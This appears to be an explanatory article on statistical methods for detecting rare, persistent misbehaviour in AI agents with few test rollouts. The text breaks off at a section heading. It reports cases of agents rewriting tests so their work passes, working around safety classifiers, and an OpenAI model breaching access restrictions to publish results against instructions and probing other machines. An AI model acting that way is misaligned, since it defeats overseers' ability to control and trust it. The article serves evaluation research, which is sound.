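# Finding rare but persistent behavioural regimes in AI systems with few rollouts

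## What a rare and persistent regime is

A rare and persistent behavioural regime is a pattern of behaviour that an AI system rarely enters but then keeps up for a long time. For example, a coding agent that normally fixes bugs might, in one job out of a hundred, start altering the tests that check its work and continue until the job ends. Evaluators want to find these regimes before the system is released, and they have to do so with few runs because each long run costs money and a person or another model then has to read the record.

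A deployed model handles far more queries than any test includes. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* contrasts evaluations of thousands of queries with deployments that may process billions a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) points out that a freshly trained model often produces undesirable text, and that later training makes this text improbable. A modest test will therefore probably miss any bad behaviour that remains in the finished system.

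### The terms

A *rollout* is one complete run of the system, from a starting point to a stopping point. For example, an evaluator might give a coding agent a program with three failing tests, a command line and an instruction to repair the program, then let it work until it declares the job done or reaches 500 actions. The *starting point* is everything in place before the agent acts, including the instruction, the state of the files, and settings such as how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. A *step* is one unit of the rollout, such as a single command or edit in this example, or one turn in a conversation. The *trace* records the rollout's messages, actions, tool outputs and, where the evaluator has access to them, the activations inside the model.

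Suppose the agent rewrites a failing test at its 180th action so that the test passes. It treats every later failure the same way until its 460th action, when it goes back to repairing the program. This behaviour is a *regime*, a recognisable pattern that the system stays in for many steps once it enters. The *onset time*, the number of steps from the start of the rollout to the first entry, is 180. The *dwell time*, the number of steps before the agent leaves the regime, is 280. The *entry rate* is the probability per step that a system outside the regime enters it, and it cannot be determined from a single trace. If an evaluator watched such agents for a million steps outside the regime and saw 20 entries, the estimated entry rate would be 1 in 50,000.

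Once an AI system enters a regime, its next step is very likely to show the same behaviour. Most mistakes don't persist like this. An agent that mistypes a file name, for example, gets an error message, corrects the name and carries on as before. If a regime has a mean dwell time of 400 steps and a constant chance of ending, it has a 399 in 400 chance of continuing into the next step and about a 78 per cent chance of continuing for a hundred steps. Language models can persist in a behaviour because they generate text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the probabilities for each token depend on all the text before it, including the model's own earlier output. Behaviour that is already in the transcript can therefore make more of the same behaviour likely.

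### Three sources of rarity

If 2 out of 200 rollouts show the regime, quite different arrangements could have produced that count, and each calls for a different kind of search.

The rarity may lie in the starting point. For example, one task in a hundred might lead to the regime nearly every time, and the other ninety-nine never. Repeating the same task then wastes rollouts, and it is better to try as many different tasks as possible. Prompts do differ in this way. Anthropic estimated how likely a model was to give a harmful answer to each prompt in a collection, and found that the highest risk rose in a regular pattern as the collection grew.

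The rarity may also come from chance, when every starting point can lead to the regime but only through an unlikely series of random choices. Dorman and colleagues studied a pure case with TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on simple children's stories. They asked how often the model would continue one fixed prompt with text that is very hard to read, so all the rarity came from the random choice of tokens. In such cases, the evaluator can learn something from repeated runs from one starting point, or from methods that make the unlikely choices more common and then correct for the change.

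The remaining possibility is delay, where the entry rate is close to zero at first and rises only after many steps, perhaps because the regime needs a long history. If the regime cannot start before step 300, then 10,000 rollouts of 50 steps will not show it, and only longer rollouts help.

An evaluator cannot tell these apart from a frequency alone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company's internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions. A few unusual tasks could provoke the behaviour reliably, or every task could carry a tiny chance of it. An evaluator who can restore the starting point of a hit can test this by running it again 20 times. If the starting point is the cause, most of the reruns will enter the regime. If every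 start carries the same 1 per cent chance, there is about an 82 per cent chance that none of them will. If the regime is delayed, onset times will cluster towards the end of the rollouts instead of spreading evenly.

### Slow is not the same as rare

A regime that takes a long time to appear can look rare even when it is nearly universal. The best-known example comes from the system card (the test report that a developer issues with a model) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic published in May 2025. Its researchers connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and told them little more than that they had complete freedom. In 90 to 100 per cent of the conversations, the copies quickly began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other effusively, and by turn 30 most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, strings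 of emoji or messages of blank space. Anthropic counted words and emoji in 200 conversations of 30 turns each, and in one of them a spiral emoji appeared 2,725 times.

Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a state that a process tends towards from many different starting points. Anthropic had not trained for this one and did not expect it. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) mentions one proposed explanation, that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of its partner's positive tendencies and the effect compounds. The paper also gives a figure of more than 90 per cent for the whole progression, including the end state. The system card does not support this, because it gives that figure for talk of consciousness and says only "most" for the end state.

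An evaluator who ran only short conversations would have missed the end state. When the researchers let the copies stop at any point, the conversations ended after about 7 turns, typically before any of the spiritual material appeared. Thousands of conversations of that length might show almost no sign of the end state, but five conversations of 30 turns would very probably be enough to find it. If at least half of all long conversations reach it, the chance that none of the five does is at most 1 in 32. The end state was usual in open-ended conversations but less common when the model had a set task or role. In automated safety tests of that kind, Anthropic saw it within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of interactions.

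Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a similar experiment on later models, with 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model. The bliss pattern appeared in 32 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and in none from the 4.5 generation onward. The newer models still ended in repetition, but of a different kind. Most conversations of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 ended in exchanges of a single emoji (66 and 57 per cent), and 55 per cent of Mythos Preview's ended in coherent but circular talk about their inability to conclude.

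Outside researchers got a different result for one of these models. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, ran 60-message dialogues between copies of the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the bliss state in the first half of the dialogue and stayed there, as did models from three other developers: Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-4.1 nano mostly did not.

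Their main comparison rests on only about five dialogues per model, but luck is a poor explanation for why Anthropic never saw the pattern in 200 conversations when it took hold in a handful of theirs. Different definitions probably explain more of the gap. Anthropic describes the pattern as long sequences of affirmations in capitals, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji. Lopez-Sola and colleagues had a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself, assign stretches of 14 messages to one of six phases. They counted the last two phases as bliss, one of which is "spiritual/meditative convergence". A calm meditative exchange with no emoji could meet the second definition but not the first. The instructions also differed. Whether a regime counts as having vanished can therefore depend on how it is defined. There is less evidence for the newest models, because the Anthropic card of September 2026 has no section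 on self-conversation.

### A case with numbers

Suppose an evaluator can run at most 200 rollouts of 500 steps each, or 100,000 steps in all. Unknown to the evaluator, the system has a regime with an entry rate of 1 in 50,000 per step and a mean dwell time of 400 steps. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the chance of leaving is constant and that the entry rate is the same from every starting point and at every step, so the regime is rare purely by chance.

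The probability that a given rollout enters the regime is

1 − (1 − 1/50,000)^500 ≈ 0.00995,

or about 1 in 100. Across the whole budget the evaluator can expect about two entries.

Two events in 100,000 steps might be negligible if each is a one-off error, but they matter more if each starts a regime that persists. In a system that ran without interruption, each entry would last 400 steps on average, with an average of 50,000 steps outside the regime before the next one. The system would spend 400/50,400 of its time in the regime, or roughly 0.8 per cent, compared with 0.002 per cent for a one-off error that starts equally often.

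The test will show less than this because a rollout will often end before the regime does. Statisticians call this *censoring*. For example, a rollout that enters the regime at step 350 has only 150 steps left. Here, each entry leaves an average of about 170 steps of the regime in the trace, well under half the true dwell time. The entire budget will probably yield a few hundred steps of the hidden behaviour, all in about two of the 200 traces.

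### Why the methods come from chemistry

Chemists who simulate molecules have long had the same problem. A molecule can keep one shape for a long time and then change to another almost instantly. The simulation advances in steps of a few femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second), so simulating one microsecond takes hundreds of millions of steps, and nearly all of them show the molecule jiggling in the shape it already had. Evaluators of AI systems also face long-lived states, rare moves between them and simulations that take a lot of computing, which is why so many of their tools come from this field and from statistical physics. Dorman and colleagues apply two of these tools to language models. *Umbrella sampling*, from the 1970s, combines several simulations that the researcher has biased towards unusual outcomes, and uses weights to recover the true probabilities.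 *Transition path sampling* cuts an existing trajectory at some point, generates a new continuation and then accepts or rejects the result. In an ordinary simulation, a molecule's next movement depends only on its present state, while a language model's next token depends on the whole text so far. A rollout also usually starts fresh and ends early instead of running until its behaviour averages out. Methods that depend on either property of molecular simulations need checking before an evaluator relies on them.

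### The order of work

The evaluator first decides how many rollouts to run and how long they should be, and works out how rare a regime that budget could reveal. The next step is to choose the starting points and decide whether to run the system as it is or push it towards unusual behaviour and correct for the push. The traces are too long to compare word by word, so the evaluator reduces each one to a few numbers that change slowly along the rollout, then groups similar stretches of trace into candidate regimes. The evaluator then measures how often each regime starts (its entry rate) and how long it lasts (its dwell time), allowing for rollouts that ended too soon. The final report should give the entry rates and dwell times with their uncertainty, and state which regimes the budget was too small to find.

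## How rare a regime a given number of rollouts can show

Before running any rollouts, an evaluator can calculate how rare a regime a given number of them is likely to reveal. The calculation uses the number of rollouts, n, and the probability, p, that any one of them enters the regime. It assumes at first that the rollouts are independent and that the judge (the person, classifier or language model that reads the traces) recognises the regime whenever it appears.

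### The chance of at least one sighting

One rollout misses the regime with probability 1 − p. If the rollouts are independent, all n of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one sighting is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

In the running case, p is about 0.00995, so on average about two of 200 rollouts enter the regime. The probability that none do is 0.99005^200, or about 13.5 per cent. Raising the chance of seeing at least one entry from 86.5 to 95 per cent takes 300 rollouts in total.

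If 1 rollout in 1,000 enters the regime, 200 rollouts have an 18 per cent chance of including it. If 1 in 10,000 does, the chance is 2 per cent. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) makes the same calculation for published sets of harmful prompts. AdvBench, a widely used set, has 520 prompts, so a model that responds harmfully to 1 prompt in 1,000 has a 59 per cent chance of giving no harmful responses to the set.

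### What a clean result establishes

Suppose the 200 rollouts show nothing. The evaluator can then ask how large p could be before an empty result became surprising. Setting the chance of an empty result to 5 per cent gives

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the *rule of three*. If a regime appears in none of n independent rollouts, the 95 per cent upper bound on p is about 3/n. For 200 rollouts, the bound is 1.5 per cent. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts that Hanley and Lippman-Hand, in their classic 1983 discussion, stressed that seeing no events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero.

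The bound means that if p were 1.5 per cent or more, a test of this size would miss the regime at most 5 per cent of the time. In the running case p is about 1 per cent, so an evaluator who never saw the regime would report a correct bound even though the regime exists. If the entry rate is the same at every step, the bound is equivalent to at most 3 entries per 100,000 steps.

To claim that p is below 1 per cent, the evaluator needs 299 clean rollouts. Many systems with a rate below 1 per cent would fail this test. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives about a 22 per cent chance of 299 clean rollouts when the true rate is 0.5 per cent, half the permitted level.

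Much smaller bounds are possible when each trial takes little compute. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write the next reply. Before checking the outcome, the researchers committed to the hypothesis that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003 per cent or more. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate that high takes 100,000 conversations without a sighting. They had about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments to analyse. Running 100,000 rollouts of 500 steps each would take 50 million steps.

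Kaur also measures how much an empty result should change an evaluator's beliefs, by comparing its probability under two candidate rates. If the candidates are 1 and 0.5 per cent, 200 empty rollouts are 0.37 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower, so the odds in favour of the higher rate should fall to about 0.37 of what they were. If the candidates are 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, the factor is 0.90, and the evaluator has learned almost nothing from the test. Even one sighting in 200 slightly favours a rate of 0.5 per cent over 1 per cent, because the expected number of sightings is one at 0.5 per cent and two at 1 per cent.

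### Enough sightings to recognise a pattern

An evaluator who does not know what the regime looks like has to notice that several odd traces have something in common. A single strange trace among 200 is easy to dismiss as an accident. The number of traces needed depends on how conspicuous the behaviour is. One conversation full of spiral emoji would probably be enough, but a habit of slightly weakening tests might go unnoticed until it had appeared several times.

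Suppose the evaluator needs five examples. The number of sightings in n rollouts follows the binomial distribution, which for rare events is close to the simpler Poisson distribution. With two sightings expected, the chance of four or fewer is

e^(−2) × (1 + 2 + 2 + 4/3 + 2/3) = 7e^(−2) ≈ 0.947,

so 200 rollouts supply five examples only about 5 per cent of the time. The table gives the figures for other requirements in the running case.

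| Sightings needed | Chance that 200 rollouts supply them | Rollouts for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.5% | 300 |
| 2 | 59% | about 475 |
| 3 | 32% | about 630 |
| 5 | 5% | about 920 |

Persistence helps a little, because each entry into the regime usually leaves many steps of the behaviour to study. But steps from a single entry cannot show which features would recur the next time, or what usually leads to entry.

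### Measuring the rate

Finding a regime takes far fewer rollouts than measuring how often it occurs. If the evaluator estimates p by dividing the number of sightings by n, the standard deviation of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error, which for small p is

√((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np).

Precision depends on the expected number of sightings, np, and not on how many rollouts it took to get them. With two expected sightings, the relative error is about 71 per cent. Reducing it to 10 per cent requires 100 expected sightings, which means about 10,000 rollouts in the running case, or fifty times the budget. If p is 1 in 100,000, the same precision requires about ten million rollouts.

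A system that fails once in 100,000 runs has what engineers call "five nines" of reliability. Kim, Gu and colleagues, in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, consider direct sampling infeasible at such rates on a limited budget. They varied the details of school mathematics problems and learned to sample the versions on which a model tended to fail, which cut the number of model runs by a factor of up to 156. This worked because a small subset of inputs caused most of the failures. In the running case, every starting point carries the same risk, so no such subset exists.

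### Repeated runs from one starting point

Ten rollouts from the same starting point may tell the evaluator less than ten rollouts from different ones. If something in the task makes the regime likely, it affects all ten. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures this overlap as the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between starting points. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the usual correction to Kish's work on surveys in 1965. With m rollouts from each starting point, the *design effect* is

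1 + (m − 1)ρ,

and dividing the number of rollouts by it gives the number of independent rollouts they are worth. For 20 starting points run 10 times each with a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 200 rollouts are worth about 54. With a correlation of zero, which the running case assumes, they would be worth the full 200. If each starting point always gave the same result, they would be worth 20.

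Rerunning the same starting points soon stops helping, because repeated rollouts from one starting point are equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent rollouts. With a correlation ρ of 0.3, 20 starting points are equivalent to at most 67 independent rollouts, however often the evaluator reruns them. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the same formula to language models that rated each item ten times. On one benchmark, the ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

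A correlation of 0.3 is low for AI agents. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) repeated most questions 64 times and found correlations between 0.30 and 0.77 on GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, and between 0.50 and 0.71 on FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts. *Unsatz* (2026), which tests agents on scientific discovery, reports 0.45 for a GPT agent, 0.55 for Claude, 0.66 for DeepSeek and 0.69 for Gemini. At 0.7, the 200 rollouts would give only as much information as 27 independent ones. But these correlations are all for task success, and the correlation for a rare regime could be very different. It would be close to 1 if only a few tasks trigger the regime, and do so every time, and zero if every task carries the same small risk.

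The design effect corrects the variance of an estimated rate, but it gives only a rough idea of the chance of seeing nothing. To estimate that chance, Kaur recommends the *beta-binomial* model, which gives each starting point its own probability, drawn from a beta distribution. With an average p of about 1 per cent, a correlation of 0.3 and 20 starting points run 10 times each, this model puts the chance of never seeing the regime at about 42 per cent. The design effect, which treats the 200 rollouts as 54 independent ones, gives 58 per cent, and the simple formula, which ignores the correlation, gives 13.5 per cent. With either correction, the chance of missing the regime is at least three times what the simple formula gives. Spreading the same number of rollouts over more starting points lowers that chance.

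Evaluators also need to be clear about what they are counting. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported harmful results for 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and one of the four prompts disrupted the model only about half the time. Readers can estimate the rate per prompt from the card, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.33 to 3.09 per cent. They cannot work out the rate per response, which is closer to what users would experience, because the card does not give the number of harmful responses. Similarly, a tester who tries a hundred prompts and adapts each one to the last answer has run one trial of a method, and would have to start the whole campaign again to run a second.

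### Intervals for small counts

Many evaluations report a rate with an interval based on the normal distribution, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For 2 sightings in 200, this interval runs from −0.4 to 2.4 per cent, although a probability cannot be negative. For no sightings, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at zero, which wrongly implies that the regime certainly does not exist. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives this collapse as one reason to avoid the method on small tests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) adjusts the standard error for correlated questions, but the adjusted version also fails when there are no sightings, because it adds up deviations from the average and every deviation is zero.

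The *exact*, or Clopper-Pearson, interval avoids the normal approximation. It excludes a value of p only if a count at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, would have a probability below 2.5 per cent under that value. For 2 sightings in 200 rollouts, the interval runs from 0.12 to 3.6 per cent, so the evaluator cannot yet tell whether the regime appears in 1 in 800 rollouts or 1 in 28.

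Bowyer and colleagues find the exact interval wider than necessary on average. They recommend either the Wilson interval, a better approximation that gives 0.27 to 3.6 per cent here, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all values of p as equally likely. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also supports Wilson. In its tests on yes-or-no results, Wilson intervals contained the true rate 95 per cent of the time overall and 91 per cent in the worst setting. For intervals based on Student's t distribution, which are similar to the normal formula's, these rates were 84 and 17 per cent.

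Bowyer and colleagues drew their true rates evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, so few were near 1 per cent, and an average over all of them can hide poor performance at the low rates that matter here. With no sightings, a Bayesian bound depends heavily on the *prior*, the distribution of p that the evaluator assumes before seeing data. After 200 clean rollouts, the equal-likelihood prior gives a 95 per cent upper bound of 1.48 per cent, almost the same as the exact method. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight on values near zero and gives 0.95 per cent, just below the true rate in the running case.

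The exact bound is therefore the safer choice when there are no sightings and the rollouts are independent. With a few independent sightings, Wilson or Bayesian intervals are usually tighter. If the evaluator has rerun the same starting points, none of these methods is enough. Bowyer and colleagues ran simulations with correlated questions, and only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group of questions gave intervals of the right width at every sample size.

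### Deciding when to stop

All these intervals assume that the evaluator chose the number of rollouts in advance. Stopping as soon as the regime appears makes it look more common, on average, than it is. If the first sighting comes in rollout N, the obvious estimate of the rate is 1/N. In the running case this averages about 4.6 per cent, more than four times the true rate, because early sightings give very high estimates, such as 10 per cent for one on the tenth rollout.

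The simplest remedy is to finish the planned 200 rollouts whatever happens. Alternatively, the evaluator can continue until a fixed number of sightings, k, and estimate the rate as (k − 1)/(N − 1), where N is the number of rollouts run. For k of 2 or more, this estimate is correct on average. Waiting for five sightings would take about 500 rollouts on average, and the evaluator could not know the exact number beforehand.

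Stopping when the results look good causes a different error. Suppose an evaluator wants to show that p is below 1.5 per cent and plans to stop after 199 rollouts if there are no sightings, after 315 if there is at most one, or after 418 if there are at most two. Each check would meet the 95 per cent standard on its own. But if p is 1.5 per cent, the evaluator has about a 9 per cent chance of passing one of the three, and every further check raises that chance.

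A *confidence sequence* solves this with a range that holds at every sample size at once, so the evaluator can check the results after each rollout and stop at any time. Some versions give ranges far too wide for rare events. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) uses a simple version whose margin is 19 percentage points after 200 rollouts. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses a tighter method based on betting.

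In its basic form, a gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets before each rollout that p is below some value u. A clean rollout multiplies the money by 1 + λu, and a sighting multiplies it by 1 − λ(1 − u), where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the bet. If p is u or more, the bets make no money on average, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. So if the money reaches 20 units at any point, the evaluator can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that p is below u.

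If the gambler spreads the money evenly over all values of λ, 200 clean rollouts give an upper bound of about 2.3 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent for a test of fixed size. Reaching 1.5 per cent takes about 300 clean rollouts, so being free to check the results after every rollout requires about 100 more. Li and colleagues extended the method to bound the chance that the next session contains a new kind of failure. On records of real coding-agent sessions, their bound was tighter than a standard bound that holds only for a sample size chosen in advance.

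## How long the rollouts must be

In the running case, the evaluator has a budget of 100,000 steps and has so far used it on 200 rollouts of 500 steps each. The same budget would allow 10 rollouts of 10,000 steps. Short rollouts cover more starting points, while long ones reach behaviour that takes time to develop. The better choice depends on how the entry rate changes during a rollout, which the evaluator usually doesn't know in advance.

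### Many short rollouts or a few long ones

If the entry rate is 1 in 50,000 at every step, the chance of seeing an entry depends only on the total number of steps. Both 200 rollouts of 500 steps and 10 rollouts of 10,000 give about two expected entries, and both have a 13.5 per cent chance of giving none. The long rollouts show more of each episode, because fewer of them end mid-episode.

Suppose the regime cannot start before step 2,000, and the entry rate is 1 in 50,000 per step from then on. Rollouts of 500 steps will never show it. Each rollout of 10,000 steps has 8,000 steps in which the regime could start, so ten of them have 80,000. The expected number of entries is then 1.6, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−1.6), or about 20 per cent.

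With a budget of B steps, rollouts of length L and a delay of D steps, the number of steps in which the regime can start is

B × (1 − D/L)

as long as L is greater than D. Rollouts only slightly longer than the delay waste most of the budget. At 2,500 steps, for example, four-fifths of each rollout is over before the regime becomes possible. Very long rollouts bring little further gain. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 steps adds 10,000 useful steps to the total and halves the number of starting points.

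Using fewer starting points makes the regime easier to miss if only one task in a hundred leads to it, even if that task does so every time and early on. An evaluator who tries 200 different tasks has a 13 per cent chance of missing the regime, but one who tries ten has a 90 per cent chance. The table compares five ways of using 100,000 steps.

| Rollouts × steps | Chance of missing a regime with a constant entry rate | Chance of missing one that cannot start before step 2,000 | Chance of missing one that 1 task in 100 triggers |
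|---|---|---|---|
| 200 × 500 | 13.5% | 100% | 13% |
| 40 × 2,500 | 13.5% | 67% | 67% |
| 20 × 5,000 | 13.5% | 30% | 82% |
| 10 × 10,000 | 13.5% | 20% | 90% |
| 5 × 20,000 | 13.5% | 17% | 95% |

No single rollout length is good at detecting both the delayed regime and the task-dependent one, so it is better to mix short and long rollouts than to compromise on a middling length. With 100 rollouts of 500 steps and 5 of 10,000, the evaluator would miss the delayed regime about 45 per cent of the time and the task-dependent one about 35 per cent. Both figures are well below the 67 per cent for 40 rollouts of 2,500 steps. The two plans use the same total number of steps, but they may need different amounts of compute, because a language model usually has more text to process at each step as the record grows.

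### What short rollouts cannot rule out

Imagine two systems that behave identically for 500 steps. One then carries on as before, while the other enters the regime at step 501 in every rollout. Both systems produce any given 500-step trace with the same probability, so an evaluator could not tell them apart even with a million such traces. However many short rollouts an evaluator runs, they learn nothing about what happens after those rollouts end unless they assume some link between early and late behaviour.

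If the entry rate is constant, as is usually assumed, 200 clean rollouts of 500 steps bound it at about 3 entries per 100,000 steps, so at most 26 per cent of 10,000-step rollouts would enter the regime. Ten clean rollouts of 10,000 steps give the same 26 per cent bound without any assumption about when the regime starts. The bound from the short rollouts still holds if the entry rate falls over time, but it fails if the rate rises.

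### A long-running model at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model built to work on its own for very long periods. About two months earlier, the company had announced that the model had disproved a conjecture in geometry. During limited, monitored use inside the company, staff saw unwanted behaviour that their existing evaluations had missed, and they paused access.

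In one incident, the model was working on a public benchmark that involves training a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its users had told it to post its results only to an internal channel, but it followed the benchmark's instructions to publish them on a public site. It spent about an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access. Earlier models had given up on this part of the task. An evaluator who stopped the test after half an hour would have seen the model keep trying, but no breach. In another incident, each action could look acceptable on its own, but the sequence as a whole was not.

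OpenAI turned the incidents into new evaluations, trained the model further, and added a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it. Staff then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. The company restored limited access, and in July 2026 it reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

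The account supports longer testing, and OpenAI recommends that evaluations match the length of real use. But it doesn't establish that length alone was the problem. The new model was more persistent than its predecessors, and its work inside the company may have differed from the test tasks in ways other than length. OpenAI doesn't give the length of the old evaluations or the number of sessions behind the incidents, so the account doesn't show whether running the same evaluations for longer would have revealed the behaviour.

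### Hazard, censoring and the Kaplan–Meier curve

To find out whether the entry rate changes during a rollout, an evaluator has to estimate it separately for different stages. In survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, the *hazard* at step t is the probability that the event happens at that step, given that it has not happened before. For the first entry into a regime, the hazard is the entry rate at that step. For the delayed regime above, the hazard is zero until step 2,000 and 1 in 50,000 afterwards.

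Censoring affects onset times as well as dwell times, which makes the hazard harder to estimate. If an agent finishes its task at step 3,200 without entering the regime, the evaluator knows only that any onset would have come later. Kaplan–Meier curves use this partial information to estimate the share of rollouts that would still be outside the regime at each step if none had ended early.

Suppose an evaluator plans ten rollouts of 10,000 steps, and the regime is much more common than in the running case. Three rollouts enter it, at steps 2,600, 4,100 and 7,300. In three others, the agent finishes without entering it, at steps 1,500, 3,200 and 5,000. The remaining four reach step 10,000 without entering it. For each onset, the evaluator counts the rollouts that were still running and outside the regime just before that step, and calculates the fraction of them that did not enter it at that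 step. The evaluator then multiplies the three fractions together.

| Onset at step | Rollouts still running and outside the regime | Fraction that got past this step | Estimated share still outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,600 | 9 | 8/9 | 89% |
| 4,100 | 7 | 6/7 | 76% |
| 7,300 | 5 | 4/5 | 61% |

In symbols, the estimated share still outside the regime after step t is

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ),

where the product runs over the onset times up to t, dᵢ is the number of onsets at each time and nᵢ is the number of rollouts still at risk just before it.

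An estimated 39 per cent of rollouts enter the regime by step 10,000. Counting 3 out of 10 would give 30 per cent, but this treats the three that ended early as if they would have stayed clean. Leaving those three out would give 3 out of 7, or 43 per cent, but would discard the clean steps they contributed. With so few rollouts, the estimate is rough. Greenwood's formula, the standard one for this purpose, gives a standard error of about 18 percentage points. The curve stops at step 10,000, so it doesn't cover later steps.

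The method assumes that rollouts that ended early would have had the same later risk of entering the regime as those that continued. This is doubtful for AI agents, because an agent that finishes quickly may have met few difficulties, while one that gets stuck keeps going. If being stuck also makes the regime more likely, the rollouts still running near the end are the riskier ones, and the curve will overstate how many of the quick finishers would have entered the regime.

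AI researchers already use these methods, mostly on short conversations. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) estimates Kaplan–Meier curves for dialogues of up to ten turns with models that take both images and text. The event is the first turn on which a safety score drops below a threshold, and dialogues whose score never does are censored. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) studies conversations of about eight turns in which a user tries to make the model contradict itself or lose track of the conversation. Median survival was about 4 turns in the quarter of conversations whose content drifted most. For the group that drifted least, the paper gives medians such as "7.8+", where the plus sign means that the true median lies beyond the observed turns. In one of its statistical models, the hazard in the high-drift group was 2.34 times that in the low-drift group.

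A larger study found a hazard that was far from flat. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait for two. They ran 84,540 rollouts of up to 20 steps with eight models. At each step, the agent could claim a small reward, which ended the rollout, or keep waiting for a larger one. The researchers fitted the model

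logit(h(t)) = α_t + Xβ,

where h(t) is the hazard at step t, logit(h) is the logarithm of h/(1 − h), and X describes the experimental conditions, whose effects are β. The term α_t takes a separate value for each step, so the hazard can rise or fall freely.

Overall, 17.6 per cent of agents claimed the reward early. A constant hazard of just under 1 per cent per step would produce that total. But the paper also gives an "initial" rate of 6.2 per cent, apparently the share that claimed at the first step. Much of the risk for these models therefore came at the start, and longer rollouts would add fewer failures than a constant hazard implies.

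The agents explained late failures differently from early ones, though. Among agents that claimed within the first six steps, 43 per cent wrote that they had acted on impulse or craving. Among those that claimed in the last six, only 16 per cent gave that reason, while 42 per cent cited a calculation of costs and benefits and 20 per cent cited fatigue. These stated reasons may not be the real causes, but an evaluator who stopped after six steps would have been misled about how the agents explained their failures.

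### What can make the entry rate change

One likely cause is that as the context (the text the model works from) fills up, early instructions make up a smaller share of it. *One Battle After Another* (2025) tests instruction following in dialogues of up to 50 turns and counts how many dialogues are still going at each turn. The steepest losses came at turns 4 to 5 and 11 to 12, and the paper attributes them to the growing number of topics and instructions the models had to track. The test itself may explain part of the earlier drop, because a simulated user's patience runs out at about that point.

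The models' ranking also depended on the length of the dialogues. MiniMax-M2 initially did about as well as GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, but its results fell sharply after turn 10, and by turn 15 it was no better than the second tier of models. An evaluator who stopped at turn 10 would have wrongly placed it in the top tier. OpenAI likewise found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long rollouts. After OpenAI trained its long-running model to remember them better, the model stayed aligned for longer, which suggests that forgetting was part of the problem.

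Summaries and stored notes could affect the entry rate separately from rollout length. Many agent systems replace older text with a summary when the context is full. If the summary leaves out a restriction, the agent will continue without it, and the entry rate could jump at that step. Many agents also save notes, so a mistaken note at step 300 can affect a decision at step 3,000. These mechanisms are plausible, but none of the studies described here separates their effects from those of a longer rollout. An evaluator can test for them by restarting the same rollout with the full text, with a summary, or with the stored notes removed, and comparing the entry rates.

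The environment changes too, often because of what the agent has already done. OpenAI's replays include two minor examples. In one, so many processes were stuck that every command hung, and the model tried to shut down every process it had permission to stop. In the other, the model found that something it expected to be running was gone, and it began exploring other machines without a good reason. A short test that starts in a clean, working environment will rarely produce such conditions, though two incidents are too few to show how much the risk rises.

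The evidence about the influence of other agents is conflicting. In some of their rollouts, Bogdanov and colleagues let agents see what their peers were doing. This had almost no effect on how many claimed the reward early, although in 5 per cent of the failures in that condition the agent cited its peers as a reason. In a much longer experiment with a richer environment, the surrounding agents seemed to have a strong influence.

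### Emergence World

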